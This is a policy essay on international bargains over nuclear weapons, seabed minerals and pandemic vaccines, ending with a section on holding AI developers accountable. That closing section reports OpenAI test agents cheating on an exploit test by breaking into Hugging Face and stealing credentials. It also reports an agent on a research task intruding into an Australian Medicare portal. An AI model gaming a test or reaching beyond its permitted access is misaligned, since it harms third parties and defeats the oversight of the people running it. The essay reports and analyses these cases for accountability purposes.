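SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and Russia and the United States owned 83% of those. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The total is still falling because the two countries are dismantling retired warheads, but the usable stockpile has started to grow. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it roughly 130 warheads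 above the previous year's estimate. China, with around 620 warheads, is expanding fastest. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Non-nuclear states gave up most of their leverage in 1995. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so they could have let it lapse or renewed it for a fixed period. They extended it indefinitely in return for promises that included completing a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the test-ban treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

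The parties review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a separate decision on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

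On disarmament, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together. Flatoff and Kimball describe how these states methodically removed specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the language that was removed or weakened, including passages on never using nuclear weapons first, a successor to New START and the urgency of disarmament. The drafters also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Even if the conference had adopted the text, it would have offered little to the states that had given up nuclear weapons.

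### Survival as an argument against the nuclear powers

Around 2010 a group of non-nuclear states, with the Red Cross and campaigners, began to invoke human survival in their arguments against the nuclear powers. Diplomats had usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence and strategic balance, subjects on which the nuclear powers could claim to know best. Doctors and relief workers could instead ask what would happen to people after an explosion.

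Norway held the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, and Mexico and Austria held two more in 2014. The Oslo meeting concluded that probably no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion. All five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the first two meetings, and only two of them, the United States and Britain, came to the third, in Vienna. Austria then issued a pledge to "fill the legal gap" by prohibiting the weapons, and more than 120 governments eventually joined it.

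In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It applies the same prohibitions to every party, which may not develop, test, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another state's. Its parties have since declared that the weapons "pose an existential threat to humanity as a whole", as a UN official recalled in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025). Russell and Einstein had made the same claim to all governments, whereas the treaty's parties had no nuclear weapons and were addressing the states that did.

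The ban treaty also created duties to victims, which the NPT had left out. Under Article 6, each party must help people in its territory harmed by nuclear weapons or tests, and clean up contaminated land. Article 7 requires other parties to help if they can, and makes any party that has used or tested the weapons responsible for assisting the countries it affected.

No state that has used or tested nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so the duty it places on states that contributed to the harm binds none of them. The Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests in Kazakhstan, but Kazakhstan, as the treaty party where the victims live, has the primary legal duty to care for them. This respects its sovereignty and gets patients to a doctor quickly, but it makes the victims' own country pay. Kazakhstan therefore proposed an international trust fund. Several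 treaties on civil nuclear power make reactor operators pay for accidents without proof of fault, but those treaties don't cover weapons tests.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the ban treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the treaty's 75 parties agreed on a UN-run programme to match donors with communities harmed by nuclear tests, but postponed the trust fund. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons argued that the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its tests, and France had expanded its compensation law. These moves may reflect the conference's influence, but veterans and victims had been pressing both countries for decades.

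### Famine in countries that stayed out of the war

The case for giving outsiders a say became stronger in 2022, when Lili Xia and colleagues published a study in *Nature Food* on hunger after nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. The researchers used a climate model to simulate the effects of several amounts of soot, then estimated the impact on four major crops and on fisheries.

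They assumed that international trade in food would stop, and that people would eat half the grain now fed to animals. Each country would give as many people as possible just enough to live on, 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest would starve. The table shows the results by the end of the second year, using food and population data for 2010. The last column is a minimum, calculated here by assuming that everyone in the countries under attack starves and subtracting those deaths from the total.

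| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Starved | Minimum share of famine deaths elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | About a third |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | About 44% |
| United States, its allies, Russia and China, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | About 60% |

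The true shares would be higher, because some people in the warring countries would survive or would already have died in the explosions. If only the United States and Russia are counted as fighting the third war, over 90% of the famine deaths happen in other countries.

The amount of soot is the most disputed assumption. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that little soot would climb high enough to cool the planet for years. Researchers who disagreed replied that the simulated district had too little to burn. Deaths could also be lower than the study estimates, because farmers might switch crops and some trade might continue. They could be higher, because the study left out radiation and the breakdown of public order, and few governments would ration food as efficiently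 as it assumes. Its totals are best read as what could happen if the fires are large. Even a tenth of the deaths in the last row would be more than 500 million.

### The Marshall Islands in court

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands took all nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice. It argued that they had failed to negotiate disarmament, which the Court's judges had unanimously called an obligation in a 1996 advisory opinion. Britain was bound by Article VI of the NPT, and the Marshall Islands claimed that customary law bound the states outside the treaty as well. It did not ask for compensation for the American tests.

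Six of the nine, including the United States, Russia and China, had not accepted the Court's authority over such a case and declined to do so. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three without deciding whether anyone had broken a duty. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, because the three governments could not have known that it opposed their particular conduct. The Marshall Islands' best evidence was a statement at the 2014 conference in Mexico, where its delegate had accused the states with arsenals of failing in their legal obligations. The judges found this too general. They split 9 to 7 on India and Pakistan and 8 to 8 on Britain, where the president's casting vote decided the case.

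A country of perhaps 50,000 people thus lost partly because it had complained about the nuclear powers as a group. Another state could avoid that mistake by first writing to each government about its conduct. The defendant would still need to have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and Britain narrowed its acceptance a few months after the judgment.

### Who can be trusted with the bomb

Supporters of the NPT often suggest that nuclear weapons are safer in some hands than in others. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined this idea in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999). He found four common arguments against letting poorer countries have the bomb: that these countries are too poor to afford it, that their rivalries make deterrence unstable, that they lack the technical skill to keep it safe, and that their leaders are not mature enough. Gusterson replied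 that each argument also applies to the countries that already have it. In 1961, for example, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding.

The political scientist Shampa Biswas argues in *Nuclear Desire* (2014) that the treaty also makes nuclear weapons more attractive, because reserving them for five great powers turns them into a mark of status that ambitious governments want. In earlier work on India's complaint of "nuclear apartheid", she argued that the country's Hindu nationalist leaders had identified a real inequality between states but were using it to distract from inequality at home.

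These criticisms are convincing against the claim that the five are wiser. They don't show that the world would be safer if more countries had the bomb, and the number of owners matters even if all are equally careful. With *n* nuclear-armed states, the number of pairs that could fight a nuclear war is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 possible pairs of opponents. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and 25 would have formed 300 pairs. Many of those pairs would never fight, as Britain and France won't, but each new nuclear state also adds an arsenal where an accident or theft could happen.

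The treaty probably deserves some of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), found that joining it made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the greater tendency of countries with little interest in the bomb to join. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and then joined, and Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus sent inherited Soviet warheads to Russia. But the United States also protected Germany, Japan and South Korea, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret weapons work. Even so, an unequal treaty can reduce a danger to everyone, including the states it treats unfairly, which gives those states a reason to stay in it but does not answer their complaint against the five.

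### Conditions for licensing a few holders

The NPT in effect allowed five states to hold a technology and trusted them to give it up later. Any regime that does this has to settle those states' duties while they still need something from the others. In 1968 the nuclear powers needed other countries to forgo nuclear weapons, and in 1995 they needed them to agree to extend the treaty. The non-nuclear states could have offered ten-year extensions, each conditional on a fixed cut in warheads that outsiders could verify. The five might have refused, and the treaty might have collapsed. But once the extension was permanent, the other states had little left to withhold except their own compliance, which protects them as well.

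A licence also needs a rule for revoking it. The NPT has none, and each holder can veto an amendment that would create one. A better system would make the licence depend on conduct, such as accepting inspections and paying for harm to outsiders, and would let a body that the holders don't control suspend it. If governments announce that they will recognise whoever has a technology by a future date, they give everyone a reason to acquire it before then.

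António Guterres compared governing AI to managing nuclear weapons during the Cold War in a September 2026 address to the General Assembly, ITWeb reports. The comparison is relevant to proposals to confine frontier AI to a few supervised projects. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a nuclear power gains little from more bombs once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. This difference would make it riskier to license only a few AI projects, because the licence holders could pull further ahead every year, and a promise to share control later would become harder to enforce the longer others waited.

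## The deep seabed and pandemics: promises to share benefits

Poorer countries, like the non-nuclear states, have bargained in humanity's name over seabed metals and samples of dangerous viruses. In both cases, they were supposed to get a share of the benefits in return for restraint or access.

### Pardo and the ocean floor

Potato-sized nodules rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned a General Assembly committee that the few countries able to collect them would divide the seabed among themselves, as European powers had divided Africa, and put weapons there. He wanted an international agency to manage the seabed beyond national limits and spend the proceeds mainly on poor countries. He estimated that the agency could take in about $6 billion a year by 1975.

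Pardo called the seabed the common heritage of mankind, a legal status under which no state may own an area or resource and all must share its benefits. Unlike a fish in the open ocean, which belongs to whoever catches it, a nodule with this status belongs to everyone, and a company may take it only on terms set by an institution that acts for mankind.

The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to 0, with the United States in favour. But the area it applied to was already shrinking, because coastal states, including many poor ones, were claiming zones that eventually reached 200 nautical miles from shore and took in most of the offshore oil. Pardo's estimate had assumed that the common area would start much closer to land. The main resource left in that area was the nodules, which nobody had yet mined at a profit.

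### The bargain in Part XI

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned the principle into treaty law. Its Part XI created the International Seabed Authority and the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run.

A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part and reserved it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Because the company did not know which part it would keep, it had a reason to divide the area evenly. The Authority also got a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

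The miner also owed money, starting with $1 million a year from the date of its contract. Once production began, it could pay either 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that, or a lower charge plus part of its profits. On metals worth $500 million a year, the first option comes to $25 million a year at first and $60 million later. If the Enterprise could not buy the necessary technology on the open market, the miner had to supply its own on fair commercial terms.

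Part XI was one side of a larger bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted their warships and submarines to pass freely through straits bordered by other countries, and developing countries accepted this partly because they were getting Part XI. President Reagan refused to sign the convention, objecting to the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production and a voting system that gave the United States too little influence. In 1983 he announced that the United States would treat the convention's navigation rules as existing law, which let it keep the navigation rights without accepting Part XI in return.

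### What the 1994 agreement removed

By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries, which could not easily pay for the Authority alone. The industrial states used this to reopen negotiations on Part XI, and an agreement of July 1994 gave them most of what they had asked for.

| Subject | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
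|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must supply it to the Enterprise if it is not for sale elsewhere | The Enterprise must buy it on the open market or get it through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise's first mine | States lend half the cost without interest and guarantee loans for the rest | States have no duty to pay, and the Enterprise starts with joint ventures |
| Payments by miners | The treaty fixes the rates | The Authority sets rates later, in line with those for mines on land |
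| Production | A ceiling protects countries that mine the same metals on land | No ceiling, but a fund to assist developing countries that lose income |
| Voting in the Authority's council | Large majorities decide | Groups of states can block decisions, and the largest economy has a guaranteed seat if it joins |

Under the 1994 agreement, the seabed remained the common heritage of mankind, and the Authority kept the reserved sites and the duty to share benefits. But the agreement removed the exact sums and most of the duties that would have cost industrial states money. Most of those states then joined. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

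The Authority has had no mining revenue to distribute, because no commercial mining has begun. The reserved sites have also not worked as the drafters intended. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explored some of them through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. The two countries stood to receive payments, but the company ran the projects.

### American licences outside the treaty

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up its processing of applications to mine the seabed in international waters. NOAA acts under a 1980 American law that Congress passed as a temporary arrangement until a treaty took effect. The law originally came with a small tax on seabed minerals to pay for the American share of any international revenue scheme. The tax lapsed after ten years in which nothing was mined. Trump's order asked officials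 to study whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible, but it did not require miners to share anything.

NOAA regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, as long as miners show reasonable regard for other states' interests. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, quote this view and map the resulting claims in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Companies have sought or received American rights there to an area about half as large as everything the Authority has designated for mining. Some of the claims overlap with sites the Authority reserves to benefit developing countries.

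The United States can reasonably say that a treaty it never joined does not bind it, but it voted for the 1970 declaration and has claimed the convention's navigation rights for more than forty years, which weakens its position. The convention's roughly 170 members may not recognise seabed claims made outside Part XI, which could matter for a company that plans to process its nodules in one of those countries. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes mounting legal risks for such companies.

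The Metals Company has applied through its American subsidiary for an exploration licence and a permit to mine commercially. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) puts NOAA's decision in mid-December 2026. NOAA will then decide only whether to certify the application, not whether to grant a permit as that headline suggests, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the project. If NOAA certifies the application, an environmental review and more public comments will follow. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that the NOAA official Erik Noble, speaking at an industry conference in Japan, promised a first permit within 12 months.

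NOAA has certified an exploration application from the same company, and opponents are already in court over it. In *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity accuses NOAA of keeping all the relevant documents from the public. Alberts and Alegría count 46 countries that want to slow or stop the industry, mostly because of the environmental damage it might do. None of these disputes would give poorer countries a share of the revenue.

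### "No one is safe until everyone is safe"

States appealed to humanity as the owner of the seabed, and they now appeal to it as a potential victim of pandemics. The usual slogan since 2020 has been that no one is safe until everyone is safe.

This is partly true as a claim about contagion. A virus that spreads anywhere can return to a country that has eliminated it, and every infection gives the virus another chance to mutate. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, when most Africans had not had a dose of vaccine, and it spread around the world within weeks. But the Alpha variant had emerged in Britain, so dangerous variants do not come only from poor countries. People can also be much safer without being completely safe. A vaccinated pensioner in Berlin was far less likely to die of Covid-19 than an unvaccinated one in Lima,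 whatever happened elsewhere.

Self-interest can also achieve less than the slogan suggests. Suppose a rich country has 10 million spare booster doses. Keeping them would prevent 1,000 deaths at home. Sending them to a country where few people have had any vaccine would prevent 20,000 deaths there. It would also reduce, by say one percentage point, the chance of a new variant that would kill 50,000 people in the rich country, which would save only 500 of its citizens on average.

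A government that counts only its own citizens will keep the doses, because 1,000 is more than 500. It would send them only if doing so cut the chance of the variant by more than two percentage points. It also has a reason to wait, since other countries' donations would protect it too. A government that counts everybody sends the doses immediately. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the problem with emphasizing the benefit at home, as the slogan does, when the best reason to send the vaccine is the 20,000 lives abroad. When Omicron arrived, rich governments responded mainly by closing borders and speeding up their own booster campaigns.

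### Indonesia keeps its viruses

For decades, countries sent influenza samples free of charge to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which used them to track the virus and passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia would have to buy and might not be able to get in a pandemic.

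Her complaint was fair, but refusing to share samples was dangerous. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people, scientists would have had less warning, and Indonesians would probably have died first. Indonesia was putting others at risk to bargain, which is hard to defend unless milder methods have failed. Poor countries had received little for their samples until then, and the refusal forced the WHO's members to negotiate.

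The 2009 swine flu pandemic supported Indonesia's complaint. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance. The WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but most arrived after the worst of the pandemic.

In May 2011 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A manufacturer that wants samples from the WHO's network must first sign a contract and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating around 10% of its vaccine production during a pandemic or reserving a similar amount at an affordable price. Manufacturers also pay half the network's running costs, and their share was initially $28 million a year. These contracts have been in use for fifteen years, according to *Pandemic Talks*, a Health Policy Watch opinion piece critical of Europe. No influenza pandemic has tested them yet, so nobody knows whether a government would let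 the promised doses leave the country.

### COVAX at the back of the queue

The framework covered only influenza, and only physical samples, not genetic data. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus online, and companies used it to design vaccines without needing a sample or signing anything. David Reddy, the head of the drug industry's international federation, thinks this open access "worked incredibly well", according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). It did help companies have vaccines ready within a year, but it left poorer countries with nothing to withhold when they wanted to buy doses.

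The WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for the whole world. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and to cover 20% of people in every participating country before any country received more. But rich governments also bought directly from manufacturers. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that high-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved about half of all pre-ordered doses by November 2020.

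COVAX got its money later, so it had to wait for doses. It relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and in March 2021 India held back exports to vaccinate its own people. The Associated Press reported that COVAX sent Britain about 530,000 doses that June, more than double what it sent to all of Africa that month. Britain was entitled to them because it had paid to take part. COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022, so it missed its 2021 target by more than half. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

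### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. It promises poorer countries a share of vaccines, tests and treatments in return for quick access to viruses and their genetic data. The Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* explains that during a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to supply the WHO with 20% of what they produce, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

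The share is larger than the one for influenza but still far from equal. If the WHO's 20% went to the poorer half of the world and the richer half bought the rest, people in the richer half would get four times as many doses each. The 20% also applies only to participating manufacturers, so if those that sign up account for only 60% of production, the WHO gets 12% of the total.

The details belong in an annex that countries had not agreed on when they adopted the main text. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and extended the talks by up to a year. The agreement cannot open for signature without the annex (WHO, 2026), and 60 countries must then ratify it before it takes effect (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with what the WHO called significant progress but no text. Negotiators plan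 three more rounds before the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026).

The main dispute is over when a company has to commit itself. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly all the regional groups at the September round wanted binding contracts with manufacturers. They have a good reason, since the treaty cannot directly bind manufacturers, which are not parties to it. Some countries would put the genetic data in a database open only to users who register and sign. Wealthy countries reply that this would slow research. Amber Scholz of the Leibniz Institute, quoted by KBIA, warns of "a huge amount of friction" for a scientist comparing viral genes with human proteins.

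James Love, who runs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed a compromise in which anybody could use the data, but a company would have to sign a contract before selling the resulting product. Scientists with nothing to sell would not have to sign. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, objects that a company the WHO approaches five years later "can just say no". She is right if only poor countries enforce the rule, because few governments would turn away a vaccine during a pandemic. If the European Union also required a contract before sale, companies would find it much harder to refuse.

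A closed database has a different weakness, because one country can undo it. If ten countries detect the same virus and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing the genome openly, the chance that all ten keep it in the closed system is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is already making separate deals that exchange health aid for data on viruses. Accepting such a deal may be sensible for a poor country that urgently needs medicine, but every deal weakens the bargaining position of other countries.

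### How CBDR came and went

Developing countries also wanted the Pandemic Agreement to include common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), a principle from the climate treaties. Rich countries objected as early as July 2022 (Ramakrishnan, 2022, *WHO*). The first full draft (WHO, 2023) still included CBDR, in the same article as the slogan about everyone being safe. Under that draft, countries with more resources and manufacturing capacity should carry more responsibility.

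That version relied on capacity and left out contribution. The omission probably suited developing countries, because pandemics have no equivalent of the two centuries in which rich countries burned coal. A new virus often comes from an animal, and the country where it first infects people may be poor. If countries had to pay for outbreaks that began on their territory, Guinea might have owed money for the Ebola epidemic that started there in 2013.

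A later text made the principle one of several options, and by the end of 2023 developing countries were complaining that negotiators had left it out. It was back in March 2024, when the EU's *REVISED Draft of the negotiating text of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2024) proposed deleting "common but" and "responsibilities", which would have left only "the differentiated capabilities of Parties". Greenup's *Thematic Text Comparison* (2024) shows that by April the principle had gone again and the text only recognised that countries have different capacities. The agreement adopted in 2025 also omits the principle.

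*Operationalizing the CBDR-RC principle in the WHO Pandemic Agreement* blames consistent resistance from developed countries. The European edit suggests they were resisting a duty that poorer countries could invoke. If a treaty says that Germany has a greater responsibility than Malawi, Malawi has grounds for a claim, which it would not have if the treaty said only that Germany can do more. The principle was designed around past emissions, which could be a reason to keep it out of a health treaty. But the 2023 draft had already adapted it by relying on capacity, so its origin is a better reason to change the name than to remove the duty.

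### Whether the share came first

The order of events differs between the four cases.

| Case | What poorer states could withhold | When the share was fixed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | Consent to free passage for foreign navies | At the same time, in 1982, but the United States took the passage and rejected the share | Weaker terms in 1994 and no mining revenue |
| Influenza | Virus samples | After Indonesia stopped sending them, and before a company receives any | Signed contracts that no pandemic has tested |
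| Covid-19 | Genetic data, which was public from January 2020 | Never | Less than half of COVAX's target for 2021 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Samples, data and ratification | A percentage in 2025, with the terms still open | Not in force |

Poorer states did best when they still had something to withhold, but the seabed case shows that agreeing on the share early is not enough. The 1982 rates were specified to the percentage point, but they did not bind the country whose companies were among the most likely to mine. The influenza contracts are stronger because the company that will owe the vaccine signs before it receives the virus.

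Separate promises also tend to weaken when one side benefits immediately and the other has to wait. A navy can use a strait the day after a treaty conference ends, while a poor country may wait fifty years to benefit from seabed nodules. One remedy is to exchange in small steps, with each new batch of samples sent only if manufacturers have kept their earlier promises. This wouldn't work for a genome, because it needs to be published only once.

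### Do sharing duties deter investment?

A company may not develop a vaccine if it has to give too much of it away. Suppose development costs $1 billion, the chance of success is 20%, and a successful vaccine would earn $6 billion after production costs. The company expects $1.2 billion on average, so the project is worthwhile. In general it invests if

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *R* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *R* the earnings, *C* the cost and *s* the share of earnings it loses. If it donates 10% of its doses, it still expects $1.08 billion. If it donates 20%, it expects $0.96 billion and drops the project. If it donates 10% and sells another 10% at half the profit, it loses 15% of its earnings and expects $1.02 billion, which is just enough.

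So a sharing duty can deter investment, and the size of the share matters. But the duty would often cost less than in this example, which assumes that the company could have sold every donated dose at full price. That is plausible in the first months of a pandemic, when supply is short, but much less so later. Governments can also cover part of the cost. The American government paid for much of the development of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, and it could have asked for a share for poor countries in return.

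The seabed supports the objection less than one might expect. Companies did complain about Part XI, and a duty to hand technology to a competitor would worry most investors. But the 1994 agreement removed that duty, and more than thirty years later there is still no commercial mine. Collecting nodules from several kilometres down is expensive, and metal prices are uncertain. The sharing duties may have discouraged investors, but they can't have been the only obstacle.

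### What partial sharing achieved

COVAX missed its target but still saved a great many lives. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories. Gavi estimates that these doses prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. The exact number deserves some caution, because it depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise and because Gavi helped to run COVAX. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every one of those countries had reached COVAX's 20% target by the end of 2021.

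These figures count against holding out for a perfect annex. If another pandemic starts before the Pandemic Agreement takes effect, poorer countries won't have even the 20%. But they need not make a partial bargain permanent, as the non-nuclear states did in 1995. Governments could adopt the annex for five years and make its renewal depend on how many manufacturers have signed contracts.

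## Holding developers and their home states to account

A duty does little for the people it protects unless they can enforce it. To do so, they need a rule, evidence that someone broke it, and a court or regulator with power over whoever did. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of an American company and an Australian government agency. OpenAI admitted both break-ins, and neither victim has sued.

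### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents from this test took credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets that looked related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

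Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that his company had neither the time nor the resources for a legal fight. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A small non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI at the end of September, although the agents had not attacked it. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports the group's claim that it was harmed by having to divert resources to explaining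 the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The claim of harm has a precedent in California, where the state's highest court in 2023 let a doctors' association sue an insurer over staff time it had spent opposing the insurer's policy.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without having suffered any harm himself, and he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI misled people about safety and that its practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A coalition of 15 states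 has also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026).

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has ruled on the case. California is seeking $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). For two named defendants and 80 violations, that would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if a judge counted violations differently, for instance by counting every person misled by a false statement. But a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more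 than the fine.

### The Medicare portal

The agent that broke into an Australian government website had been given the harmless task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

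OpenAI's security team knew about the break-in by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September, 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI took 54 of those days to notice the break-in and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took 9 to tell the prime minister's office. Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

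On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and accepted that this was a mistake. In November the government announced a regulator that could penalise developers for reporting incidents late or refusing independent checks. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would be guilty if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

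The new rules will come too late to cover the June break-in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI will probably face no consequences. The police said only that they did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hacking laws usually require proof that someone meant to get in without permission, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did. The proposed offence avoids this difficulty by punishing the company for poor precautions. Britain has had a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery since 2011.

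### What a home state owes other countries

A government in Australia's position might also have a complaint against the United States, OpenAI's home state. International law has long held that a state must not let people use its territory to harm other states. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the American border, and an arbitration tribunal made Canada pay, although a private company owned the smelter. In 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

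This duty is now one of due diligence, as in the Court's 2025 climate opinion, and depends on what a government knows or should know. For AI, reasonable measures would probably include finding out which developers have dangerous models, requiring tests and warning other governments. If American officials had learned of the Medicare break-in in August and kept quiet, their position would have resembled Albania's. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that they knew.

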